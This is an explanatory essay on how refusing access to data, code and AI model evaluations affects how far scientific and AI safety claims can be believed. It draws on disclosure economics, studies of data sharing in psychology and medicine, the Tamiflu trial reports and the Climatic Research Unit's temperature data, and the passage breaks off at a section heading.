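# How Restricting Access to Data and Evaluations Affects Trust in Scientific and Safety Claims

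## What restricted access does to a claim

Scientists and AI developers often make claims that other people can check only with material the claimant controls. For example, checking a climatologist's temperature series requires the station records it was computed from, and checking an AI company's claim that its newest model cannot help a novice build a weapon requires access to the model. Claimants sometimes refuse to share this material or share only part of what was requested, and readers then have to decide how much to believe without a full check.

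Withholding means not giving others the data, code, records or system they need to check a claim, for whatever reason. Manipulation means altering or inventing evidence, or selecting it to mislead. Most reasons for withholding have nothing to do with manipulation, and a refusal alone does not prove manipulation. People tend to confuse the two because anyone who has manipulated evidence has good reason to withhold it. Openness does not rule out manipulation either, since a claimant can publish every file and still have invented the numbers in them.

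Credibility is how strongly a well-informed person should believe a claim, given the evidence available to them. Trust is how far people are actually willing to rely on the person or institution making the claim. Trust can exceed credibility, as when customers take a company's word about its own product, or fall short of it, as when the public stops believing a finding that several independent groups have confirmed. Access directly affects credibility because it changes the evidence available. Experiments are needed to find out how much trust changes as a result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the aim of outside audits of AI companies as "justified confidence", which amounts to trust that matches credibility.

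### What a claimant can hold back

An outsider with the raw data can carry out a re-analysis, repeating the original analysis or applying different methods to the same data. Without the raw data, the outsider can only collect new data, and if the new result disagrees, nobody can tell whether the first team made a mistake or the two samples differ. Code matters too, because published descriptions of a method leave out small choices, such as how to fill a gap in a record or which outliers to drop. Someone with the data but not the code may therefore fail to reproduce a figure and still not know whether it is wrong.

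Claims about AI usually concern a running system, and the usual way to check them is with an evaluation, a structured test of what the system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that developers limit: access to the model, information about it, and time. Testers who can only send queries and read the answers cannot examine the model's internal activity. Testers without access before release must use the commercial product, whose guardrails can hide the model's abilities and whose usage limits may keep samples too small to support a conclusion.

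Test questions are an exception, because keeping them secret can make the test more reliable. If a model was trained on the questions, a high score may reflect little more than memorization. Benchmark makers therefore keep a held-out set, which consists of test questions the model's developer cannot see. This secrecy does not help readers if the developer has access to the questions.

Companies also hold internal records of how they trained a model, how they divided up their computing power, who approved a release and what those people knew. The public mostly sees what the developer selects from this material for a system card (sometimes called a model card), which reports a model's evaluations and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that such public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or left out bad results.

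Finally, a claimant can give full access to the evidence and still control what is published. Even if a third party (a person or body that is neither the claimant nor under the claimant's control) reads the full record, the contract may let the company remove passages from the report before publication (redaction), delay the report or block it. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that grant access to non-public material typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The reader may receive only an attestation, a formal statement that something is true, made by someone who has seen evidence the reader cannot see. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer's offices or systems with access to non-public material, can face the same limits.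 A partial remedy is disclosure of conditions, in which the report states what the evaluators asked for, what the company refused and what it redacted.

### Why claimants refuse

Some claimants lack the authority to share the data behind their claims. A weather service or a hospital may have supplied the data on condition that nobody passes them on, or patients may have agreed to their use in only one study.

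AI developers worry about trade secrets and security. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can infer its size and architecture. Testers with access to the filters that block dangerous requests learn how to get round them, and that knowledge could leak. People who evaluate several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Safeguards against these risks take staff time, and the staff who know how to set them up may be too busy.

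Workload also discourages scientists from sharing, since someone has to clean up the files, document the code and answer the questions that follow, usually for no credit. Researchers may also distrust the person asking, expecting a hostile reader to search the data for apparent errors and publish them whether or not they matter. Some claimants refuse access because they have something to hide.

Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the security risks of wider access, because worrying behaviour by a model could become public. Restricting access for this reason seems closer to concealment than to security, since a developer whose model behaves well has much less to fear from exposure.

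Anyone can give a reason for restricting access, and a claimant who is hiding something will pick a respectable one. Reasons help the reader mainly when the reader can check them, for instance when the claimant produces the confidentiality agreement it cites.

### Refusal as a signal

A refusal to give access is evidence against a claim if people with unsound claims refuse more often than people with sound ones. Suppose a reader has 90% confidence in claims of a certain kind, and so expects 900 out of 1,000 to be sound. If access is refused for 30% of the sound claims and 60% of the unsound ones, that leaves 270 sound claims and 60 unsound ones with restricted access. A claim picked at random from these 330 has about an 82% chance of being sound, so the refusal should lower the reader's confidence by about eight percentage points.

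Now suppose sound claimants hardly ever refuse, say 5% of the time, while unsound ones still refuse 60% of the time. The refusers are now 45 sound claimants and 60 unsound ones, and belief falls to 45/105, about 43%. If both groups refuse equally often, belief stays at 90%, however annoying the refusal may be. In general, with *a* for the share of sound claimants who refuse and *b* for the share of unsound ones:

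belief after refusal = 0.9*a* / (0.9*a* + 0.1*b*)

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. Refusal rates of 3% and 6% give the same 82% as rates of 30% and 60%.

The reasons for refusing access therefore affect the calculation. A contract with a weather service binds careful and careless scientists alike, so the two rates stay close together where such contracts are common. Concealment raises only *b*. Anything that makes safe access easier should lower *a*, because a sound claimant then has less reason to refuse, and the same refusal becomes more damaging. Charnock and colleagues argue that AI companies can probably handle most of the security and staffing problems with methods other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and interfaces that let a tester probe a model without receiving a copy. If they are right, refusals by AI developers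 should count more heavily against their claims than they once did. They concede that some privacy-preserving tools are still too inefficient and burdensome to use dependably at scale, so these problems can still excuse some refusals.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows *a* and *b* for climatologists or AI companies. Two honest readers can reach 82% and 43% from the same refusal because they disagree about how a sound claimant would behave.

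### The check that never happens

Refusing access can also reduce trust when the refusal is no evidence against the claim. Suppose that everyone in the earlier example of 1,000 claims grants access to an auditor who catches 80% of unsound claims and never faults a sound one. All 900 sound claims pass, along with 20 of the 100 unsound ones, so a claim that passes has a 900/920 chance of being sound, or about 98%. If claimants with sound and unsound claims refuse equally often, a refusal leaves the reader's confidence at 90%, about eight points lower than it would be after a passed audit.

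Audits sort claims but don't raise the average belief in them. Belief rises to 98% for 920 of the claims and falls to zero for the other 80, so the mean stays at 90%. A regulator who will approve a product only when at least 95% sure that its safety claim is sound can approve none of the 1,000 without audits, but can approve 920 with them and reject 80 bad ones. A claimant who knows the claim is sound can count on ending up at 98%, while one who knows it is unsound faces an 80% chance of exposure, which is one reason to expect the two groups to refuse audits at different rates.

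Both effects can operate at once. If 30% of sound claimants and 60% of unsound ones refuse an audit, 630 sound and 40 unsound claimants agree to one, so agreement alone raises belief that a claim is sound to 94%. Passing the audit raises it to almost 99%. If the claimant refuses, belief falls to 82%.

How much a passed audit raises confidence in a claim depends on how good the audit is, and partial access makes audits worse. Charnock and colleagues expect limited access to produce more false negatives, in which the tester misses a dangerous ability. If the auditor catches only 20% of unsound claims, a pass raises a reader's confidence from 90% to only about 92%.

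Audits can also wrongly fault sound claims, which helps explain why an honest claimant might hesitate to give access. Suppose an auditor wrongly faults one in ten of 900 sound claims. Then 90 sound claims fail along with the 80 unsound ones, so about 53% of the failed claims are sound. A reader who knew this would give a failed claim about a 53% chance of being sound, while a reader who took every failure at face value would give it no chance. A scientist who fears the second kind of reader has some reason to withhold the data.

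### Reading silence as the worst case

In 1981, economists took the signalling argument much further and concluded that, under the right conditions, nobody withholds anything. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether the law must compel sellers to disclose or need only forbid lying. His example is a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Expecting this, the seller prints the true number. Because lying is banned, the argument covers only withholding.

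This example applies the same reasoning to five equally common quality grades. The audience assigns each silent claimant the average grade of all silent claimants.

| Grades still silent | What silence is worth | Grades that gain by disclosing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

When everyone is silent, people assume a silent claimant has the average grade of 3, so claimants with grades 4 and 5 disclose. The average among those still silent then falls to 2, so claimants with grade 3 disclose too, and this continues until only the worst claimants are silent and everyone knows it. Researchers call this unraveling. In the earlier arithmetic, *a* is then zero and a refusal lowers belief as far as it can go.

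Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. He reasons that a salesman can always disclose everything, so in equilibrium no salesman receives a lower valuation than full disclosure would have brought. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so they could overrate one salesman only by underrating another. Since no salesman is underrated, buyers overrate nobody. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

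Milgrom acknowledged that his result holds only if communication is free and the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which means being able to detect that something is missing. He suggested that making the amount of data the salesman has uncertain would be a promising way to relax this requirement, but he did not develop the idea.

### Where the argument fails

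Disclosure usually has a cost. In *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the accounting literature, Verrecchia (2001) describes his 1983 result that when disclosure is costly, managers reveal the news that most improves their firm's value and withhold the rest, even though investors know that withheld news tends to be worse. He considers the loss of proprietary information the most compelling such cost, which is the same as the trade-secret reason for restricting access.

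Suppose that disclosure in the example takes 1.2 grades off what a claimant gains. While everyone is silent, silence is worth 3, so a grade 5 claimant discloses and nets 3.8. A grade 4 claimant would net 2.8 and at first does better by staying silent. Once grade 5 claimants have disclosed, silence is worth only 2.5, so grade 4 claimants disclose too. Silence is then worth 2, and a grade 3 claimant would net only 1.8 by disclosing, so grades 1, 2 and 3 all stay silent. A reader who assumes the worst about a silent claimant would be wrong in two cases out of three.

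A cost prevents unraveling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing, as *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out. In the example, if the cost is 0.4 of a grade, everyone from grade 2 upward still discloses. If it is more than two grades, even grade 5 stays silent, and silence then carries no information. The cost needed to keep some claimants silent depends on how far apart they are. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), claimants differ only in how old their information is, and the gap in value between one age and the next shrinks as the information gets older, so any cost, however small, leaves some of them silent.

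The same cost can also support more or less disclosure depending on how suspicious the audience is at first. If the cost is again 1.2 but the audience initially assumes that silent claimants are grade 1 rather than average, a grade 3 claimant does better by disclosing, which nets 1.8. Disclosing is still the better choice after the audience works out that the remaining silent claimants average 1.5.

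The other classic failure of disclosure can occur even when disclosing costs nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the firm's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders cannot be sure the manager has any such information. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the model, a sender with evidence can pretend to have none, and one without it cannot prove that they have none.

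Suppose 50 of 100 claimants have no grade to disclose, while the other 50 know their grades, with ten at each grade from 1 to 5. The audience values a claimant without a grade at the average, 3. If claimants with grades 3, 4 and 5 disclose, the silent group consists of the 50 without a grade, ten with grade 1 and ten with grade 2, and its average is (150 + 10 + 20)/70, or about 2.6. Claimants with grade 2 do better by staying silent and those with grade 3 do better by disclosing, so disclosure stops at grade 3. Similarly, outsiders can't distinguish a company that never ran a particular safety test from one that ran it and disliked the result. If a company could prove that it never ran the test, the unraveling would start again.

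Unraveling can also fail when the audience has only a few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses receivers who choose among finitely many actions, such as a policymaker with a handful of alternatives. Suppose the audience in the example only decides whether to rely on a claimant, and relies on anyone whose expected grade is 3 or better. If every claimant is silent, the expected grade is exactly 3, so the audience relies on them all. A claimant with grade 5 then gains nothing by disclosing it, and the audience relies on claimants with grades 1 and 2, whom it would reject if it knew their grades.

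Readers can also take in only a limited amount of evidence. Milgrom analysed a case in which a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. This assumption protects the buyer, but it depends on knowing how much there was to show. Someone reading a system card that reports twelve tests cannot apply it without knowing whether the developer ran twelve or two hundred. Selective disclosure then starts to mislead, and withholding results gradually becomes manipulation.

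Grossman's original question was about law. Under his assumptions, a ban on lying is enough to get a claimant to open its records, but it is not enough if disclosure is costly or nobody can tell what information the claimant has.

### Claims that carry their own check

Some claims can be checked without any more help from the person who makes them. If someone says that a large number is the product of two smaller ones and names the two, anybody can multiply them to check. For cases where quality is too costly to describe or verify, Grossman proposed warranties as a substitute. A buyer cannot easily inspect how well a car is built but will notice if it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdown. Buyers will take anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign. His model assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product, which is less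 plausible when it also depends on how the owner drives.

A machine-checked proof lets readers verify a long mathematical argument directly, just as multiplying the factors lets them verify a factorization. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone with the file can run the program again. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how many attempts failed first. Refusing to release the notebooks, or the AI system that found the argument, therefore gives readers almost no reason to doubt the theorem. If the check leaves a reader 99.9% sure, the refusal pattern that lowered belief from 90% to 43% would lower this reader's belief only to about 98.8%.

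The program checks the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means what the author's prose says it means, since a slip in one definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. Readers should also look at which unproved assumptions the file brings in. The file is open, so anyone with the skill to read it can check both. The proof is enough to establish that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show how it was found. If a company says that its system found the proof without human help, the evidence is in logs that the company controls.

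## Whether refusal predicts error, and how people react to it

How strongly a refusal suggests error depends on how often people with sound claims refuse and how often people with unsound claims do. Psychologists have come close to measuring both rates in their own field, because a reader can catch some statistical errors in a psychology paper without seeing the data.

### Errors in papers whose authors kept the data

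A psychology paper usually reports each result as a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which reflect the sample size) and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the effect did not exist, and psychologists conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a reader can recompute it and check whether it matches the reported one.

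*Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) used this check to compare authors who had shared their data with authors who had not. In 2005 Wicherts and other colleagues had requested the data behind 141 papers to find out how much outliers affected the results. Although all the authors had signed a statement promising to share data for such purposes, 73% did not. The 2011 study recomputed 1,148 results presented as significant in 49 of these papers, which came from two journals.

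Researchers shared no data for 28 of the 49 papers. In three cases they refused, saying that they had lost the data or had no time to prepare them. In thirteen they never answered, and in twelve they promised the data but had still not sent them six years later. These 28 papers contained about half of the results but 36 of the 49 mismatched p-values. Nearly all the mismatches made the evidence look stronger than it was. Seven papers presented a result as significant that was not significant when recomputed, and all seven were among the 28.

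Wicherts and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. Fear of exposure would produce it, but so would differences in tidiness, since a researcher with orderly files will find it easier both to copy numbers correctly and to send the data on request. Readers deciding how much to believe a paper need to know whether the pattern is real more than they need to know its cause.

Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023) tested that in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*. They first repeated the analysis on the original data and got the same numbers. They then used a program called statcheck to extract and recompute p-values from papers that four other journals had published in 2012 and whose authors had received a similar data request. The program found 3,175 usable results in 286 papers, and the team checked by hand every error it flagged. Papers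 with shared data had 17% fewer mismatches (95% confidence interval from 47% fewer to 31% more), compared with 56% fewer in the original study.

The counts of papers that wrongly presented a result as significant can go straight into the earlier arithmetic.

| | Wicherts and colleagues | Claesen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers checked | 49 | 286 |
| Authors not sharing, among papers with such an error | 7 of 7 (100%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
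| Authors not sharing, among papers without one | 21 of 42 (50%) | 164 of 265 (62%) |
| Papers free of such errors, overall | 86% | 93% |
| Papers free of such errors, where authors did not share | 75% | 92% |

Learning that an author had not shared data should have lowered a reader's confidence by about 11 percentage points in the first sample, but should have made almost no difference in the second.

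The second sample is nearly six times as large, so it is better evidence, though statcheck misses results in tables or non-standard formats. When Claesen and colleagues used uncorrected statcheck results for the original papers, the link between withholding data and mismatches disappeared in that sample too. This shows that the 2011 finding depended on a handful of papers, but it does not refute the finding, because some of the errors statcheck flagged were false alarms. Claesen and colleagues also describe three earlier studies by Nuijten and colleagues (2017), which found no convincing link between open data and fewer mismatches.

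Both teams could count only the errors visible in the published papers. A paper with consistent p-values can still rest on miscoded or invented data, and nobody can check for that when the data are withheld.

### When almost everyone refuses

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined 3,556 articles that open-access journals published in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors said they were willing to share their data. When the team asked for it, 93% of these authors declined or did not respond, and 122 (6.8%) supplied the data.

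A refusal rate this high leaves little room for refusal to reveal anything. Suppose again that 90% of claims are sound, and make the assumption least favourable to those who refuse, which is that every claimant with an unsound claim is among them. If a share *r* of all claimants refuse, then

lowest possible belief after refusal = 1 − 0.1/*r*

If 93% of people refuse, a refusal can lower belief in a claim only from 90% to about 89%, because most people with sound claims also refuse. Belief can fall as low as 86% at the 2005 refusal rate of 73%, and as low as 23% if only 13% refuse.

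Many of the reasons for not sharing are mundane. For *Data is not available upon request*, Hussey (2025) asked for the data behind 52 articles that used the same psychological test, writing to at least two authors of each and offering to keep the data private if necessary. He received data for 14. Some of the researchers he contacted had retired, left academia or gone on maternity leave, and others agreed to share and then stopped replying. Authors whose articles promised data on request supplied it in 3 of 18 cases, while authors who had made no statement did so in 8 of 31. The difference is well within chance, but these results give no reason to think better of a paper for promising data on request.

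Authors also seem to face few consequences for breaking a promise to share data. *Promised Data Unavailable?* (2026), a commentary on journals that require data statements but do not enforce them, mentions the cynical explanation that this lets journals get credit for openness without paying for enforcement.

Refusal is much rarer when the person asking has something the author wants. In *Ask, and it shall be given you*, Bramley (2024) reports that when the journal *Anaesthesia* asked for anonymised patient data from trials it was still considering for publication, authors provided data for 59 of 68 trials (87%). Of the other nine groups, one cited ethical concerns, and another would provide the data only if the journal accepted the paper. A refusal in these conditions could be quite damaging, although Bramley did not test whether the nine trials without data were worse than the rest.

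Researchers in six of the 68 trials responded to the request by reporting mistakes in their own manuscripts before anyone else had opened a file, apparently because the prospect of scrutiny had made them look again.

### What editors found in the files

*No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) describes a much worse experience. As editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, Miyakawa handled 180 manuscripts in less than three years and asked for the raw data behind 41 of them. Researchers withdrew 21 of the 41, and he rejected 19 of the other 20. Of those 19, nine had come with partial data or none, and seven had data that did not match the results.

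Miyakawa asked for raw data only when the results struck him as "too beautiful to be true", so his figures apply only to suspicious papers. He also had no comparison group. Some authors may have withdrawn to try a less demanding journal, or because the same letter asked for exact p-values and for corrections where they had run many tests. He suspects that some of the data never existed. He also estimates that fabrication may affect more than a quarter of submissions, but he calls this a rough guess, and it comes from two informal Twitter polls.

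In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020), an editor at the journal, examined 526 trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of the trials, and he found false data in 67 of these (44%). Among the 373 trials without a spreadsheet, he found false data in six (2%). He judged 40 trials in the first group and three in the second so badly flawed that a journal would have had to retract them, and called these "zombie" trials.

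The 44% is not an estimate for trials in general. Until early 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that had already aroused suspicion. The journal then began requesting them routinely, but mainly for trials from the countries that submitted the most. The rate was nearly the same in the routine period, when his counts imply false data in 59 of 137 spreadsheets, or 43%. The "false" category is also broad, covering both wrong calculations and copied blocks of patients, and Carlisle says the paper's main problem is that it records his opinion.

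The 2% is more instructive. Carlisle could not see the problems in trials without spreadsheets, so the figure is no reason to believe that those trials were over twenty times cleaner. He edited one trial through five revisions and published it in March 2019, then obtained the spreadsheet and found several copied segments. Whatever the reason a spreadsheet was missing, its absence prevented a check that might have exposed a bad trial.

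An editor would probably have had few other ways to spot the bad trials. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, reexamined 209 trials from the last year of Carlisle's period, so their evidence overlaps with his. They labelled 35 trials problematic, meaning bad enough to retract, and all 35 were among the 138 with patient data. The problematic trials were all single-centre and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably set them apart. Ten of the 35 manuscripts said that data were openly available or available on request, as did 24 of the other 174. Offers of data were, if anything, more common among the problematic trials, although the numbers are small.

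Open data do not guarantee correct numbers either. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* reports an attempt to recompute the results of 25 psychology articles that had received a badge for open data. In 16 of them, at least one number was initially off by more than 10%. Help from the original authors resolved six of these cases, but the other ten articles still did not fully reproduce. The main cause was unclear descriptions of the analyses, and the errors did not appear to change the articles' conclusions. If the data had been withheld, readers could not have found these errors or learned that they were mostly harmless.

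### The Tamiflu trial reports

The best-known case in which access changed an assessment concerns Roche's influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu). Governments stockpiled it against a pandemic, partly because they believed it prevented complications and kept people out of hospital. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Much of the support for that belief came from *Impact of Oseltamivir Treatment on Influenza-Related Lower Respiratory Tract Complications and Hospitalizations* (Kaiser et al., 2003), which pooled ten Roche trials and reported 59% fewer hospital admissions among infected patients. Eight of the ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal.

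Reviewers working with Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence, relied on the pooled analysis in 2006. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that they had never seen most of the trials behind it. The reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have barred them from disclosing even its existence, and the reviewers declined to sign. They left out the eight trials and concluded they could no longer support the claim about complications. At this point their assessment of the drug had changed only because they could not check the evidence.

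They wanted the clinical study reports, the long documents that a company prepares for regulators, with the trial's protocol and detailed results. They obtained some from the European Medicines Agency, and in 2013 Roche agreed to release the rest. Jefferson and colleagues (2014) based their new review, *Neuraminidase Inhibitors for Preventing and Treating Influenza*, on these reports. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. They found no reliable effect on hospital admissions. The drug seemed to reduce pneumonia, but mostly in trials that relied on patients' own unverified reports, and the effect disappeared in trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. Treatment also caused nausea and vomiting, each in roughly one extra patient for every 20 to 30 treated.

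Roche rejected the overall conclusions. It called the reviewers' methods unclear and inappropriate, and noted that regulators around the world had approved the drug. Other defenders argued that the reviewers should have considered observational studies, because the trials enrolled mostly healthy people and so included few severe cases. Muthuri and colleagues (2014) had analysed the records of more than 29,000 hospital patients with pandemic influenza and found lower mortality among those who took drugs of this class. Roche had helped to fund that study. Patients who get a drug in hospital may also differ from those who don't in ways that aren't in the records.

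Dobson and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir Treatment for Influenza in Adults*, made a stronger reply, also with Roche funding. They re-analysed patient-level data from nine trials and found a similar shortening of symptoms across all patients, but also 63% fewer hospital admissions among those with confirmed influenza. Much of the disagreement is about which patients to count. An influenza drug can't be expected to help people with some other infection, which favours counting only confirmed cases. Jefferson and colleagues objected that the drug may affect the antibody tests used to confirm infection, which would make the confirmed cases in the two arms of a trial no longer comparable. Hanula and colleagues (2023), who pooled 15 trials and also counted only confirmed cases, found no clear reduction in admissions among outpatients.

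The reports did not settle every question about the drug, but they shifted the argument from whether to trust a summary to definitions and patient groups, which outsiders could examine for themselves. The dispute became famous because the assessment changed, so it is a poor guide to how often withholding reports hides a weaker result.

### How people treat silence

Grossman and Milgrom expected a rational audience to read silence as the worst case. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game much like the earlier example of five grades. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or stays silent, but cannot lie. A receiver then guesses the number. Senders earn more when the guess is high, and receivers earn more when it is accurate.

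Senders revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent, so senders benefited from hiding low numbers. Senders predicted these guesses fairly accurately, but many receivers misjudged what silence meant. Receivers became more sceptical when the experimenters told them the true number after each round.

This is measured behaviour, since the players' earnings depended on their choices. But the setting was very simple, in that silence could only be deliberate and the players had no earlier opinion of each other. People who already distrust a company or a scientist may well react to silence much more harshly. The effect of feedback seems relevant outside the laboratory, because a reader who gives a silent claimant the benefit of the doubt rarely learns what the claimant withheld.

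### What people say about openness

Surveys suggest that the public values open data. In January 2019 the Pew Research Center asked about 4,500 American adults how their trust in research findings would change if the researchers made their data public. Pew reported in *Trust and Mistrust in Americans' Views of Scientific Experts* (2019) that 57% said they would trust the findings more, 34% said it would make no difference and 8% said they would trust them less. For review by an independent committee, 52% said they would trust the findings more. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and the question had just drawn their attention to openness. Someone reading a news story about a study may never learn whether the data are open.

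Experiments avoid part of this problem by giving different people different descriptions and comparing their ratings. *Trusting on the Shoulders of Open Giants?* (Song, Markowitz and Taylor, 2022) found that open-science practices increased trust among both the public and academics. *Open Science and Public Trust in Science* (Rosman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 504 people and an experiment with 588, both in Germany. It also found that open practices increased trust, though the experimental results were less consistent. It found no evidence for its hypothesis that openness would offset distrust of privately funded research. That result matters for companies, which might hope that publishing their data will make up for their commercial interest in the findings.

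Both experiments measured trust with questionnaires. Participants did not have to take a drug, spend money or change a plan based on the research, so the results are evidence about attitudes, though better evidence than Pew's question. People may also rate an open study more highly without checking anything, in which case a badge or a promise to share data could earn as much trust as usable data. Because few authors keep such promises, that trust would often be misplaced.

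The evidence about AI companies is thinner still, and it is too weak to show whether outside audits or fuller disclosure change people's trust in them. The closest large survey, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance mechanisms were in place. These mechanisms included human oversight and adherence to standards as well as independent verification, so the result does not isolate the effect of an audit. The question was also about AI systems, not the companies that make them. A useful experiment would give people the same safety claim with a full outside audit, a redacted one or a refusal, and then test whether they acted differently, for instance when choosing a product for something that mattered to them.

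## The Climatic Research Unit's temperature data, 2002 to 2011

For years, the Climatic Research Unit, a small group of climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England, refused requests for the weather records behind its history of global temperature. In November 2009, somebody published about a thousand of the unit's emails. Three inquiries followed, and in 2011 a regulator ordered the university to release data it had withheld. Outsiders rarely see the private reasoning behind a refusal to share data, but with these documents they can compare the reasons the unit gave in public with those its director gave his colleagues. They can also judge whether anyone needed the withheld files to test the result.

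### From thermometers to a global average

According to Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, the unit builds its series from monthly temperatures at about 4,000 of the world's 7,000 or more land stations. It checks the temperatures for errors, then subtracts each station's normal, which is its average for 1961 to 1990, from every reading at that station. Climatologists call the difference an anomaly.

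Suppose a mountain station with a July normal of 8.0°C records 8.6°C one year, while a nearby valley station with a normal of 20.0°C records 20.4°C. Their anomalies are +0.6°C and +0.4°C, which average +0.5°C. If the mountain station then closes, the average raw temperature rises by almost six degrees, but the average anomaly changes by only a tenth of a degree. The unit averages the anomalies within boxes of five degrees of latitude by five of longitude and then combines the boxes, so that regions with many stations do not dominate the result.

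Some records need adjusting first. If a station moves uphill, its readings drop suddenly even though the climate hasn't changed. The unit adjusted 314 of the 3,276 station records in its 1986 series and 298 of the 4,138 in its 2006 series, CRUTEM3.

National weather services had taken the readings. Most were available in two public archives in the United States, the Global Historical Climatology Network and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. The unit obtained others directly from weather services, some of which did not allow it to share them. The unit held copies of public readings, restricted readings, a list of the stations it had used, and the program that averaged the readings. People arguing about "the data" often did not distinguish between these.

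### The hockey stick

The best-known requesters had already clashed with climate scientists over a different temperature record. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes used tree rings, ice cores and corals to estimate northern hemisphere temperatures back to 1400, and a year later they extended the estimate back to 1000. Their graph was fairly flat for centuries and then rose sharply in the twentieth, so people called it the hockey stick.

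In 2003 Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian with a background in mining, asked Mann for the data behind the graph, and a colleague of Mann's sent him a file. McIntyre and the economist Ross McKitrick then reported that they could not reproduce the graph. Mann and his colleagues replied that the two had in effect discarded 77 of the 95 tree-ring series from before 1500. Mann and his colleagues published a corrected list of their data in 2004, but Mann did not release his program until 2005, after a congressional committee chairman demanded it.

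McIntyre and McKitrick also found a statistical flaw. Mann's method compared each tree-ring series with its recent average instead of its average over the whole period. This gave extra weight to any series with an unusual recent rise or fall, so the method could produce a hockey-stick shape from random noise.

In 2006 the US National Research Council agreed that the method could bias the shape of the graph and advised against using it, but found that it had little effect on the result. The council had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the past 400 years, and considered it plausible that the same was true for the past 1,000 years. It had much less confidence in Mann's claims about the single warmest decade or year. Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann later reproduced the graph closely from the original data, and estimated the effect of the disputed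 step at about 0.05°C. Access to the data had allowed researchers both to find the mistake and to establish that its effect was small.

### Requests and refusals

McIntyre began asking the Climatic Research Unit for station data in 2002. Phil Jones, its director, later said he had tried to help at first but soon received more requests than he had the time or permission to meet.

In his emails, Jones emphasized a different reason. Writing to a colleague in May 2004 about McIntyre's requests for tree-ring and similar series, he gave three reasons for sending nothing: he did not have some of the series, he had obtained others through personal contacts, and "mostly" he expected McIntyre to "distort and misuse them". Russell and colleagues quote the email but add that they do not suggest the accusation was correct.

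Jones was just as frank with Warwick Hughes, a freelance earth scientist in Australia who wanted the raw station data. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) reproduces his reply. He told Hughes that the unit was not supposed to pass on some of its data, but that he would still refuse if the World Meteorological Organization agreed to the release. He objected to Hughes looking for errors, which is part of checking any data. The unit had invested about 25 years in the work, he wrote, and "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it".

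From January 2005 the unit was also subject to the Freedom of Information Act and the Environmental Information Regulations, which gave anyone a right to information held by a public body, including a university, unless an exemption applied. The university normally had 20 working days to answer, and requesters did not have to say why they wanted the information.

The university logged its first formal request about the unit's work in January 2007. The requester wanted a list of the stations used in the current series and their raw data. The university refused because the data were in public archives, and did not mention the list. In April the requester said this was like being shown two huge piles of data and told that the answer was in there somewhere. The archives sometimes had different versions of the same station's record. The university promised the list on appeal and released it on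 1 October. It is unclear what the eight-month delay protected, since the unit had published an equivalent list with its 1986 series.

### Sixty requests in five days

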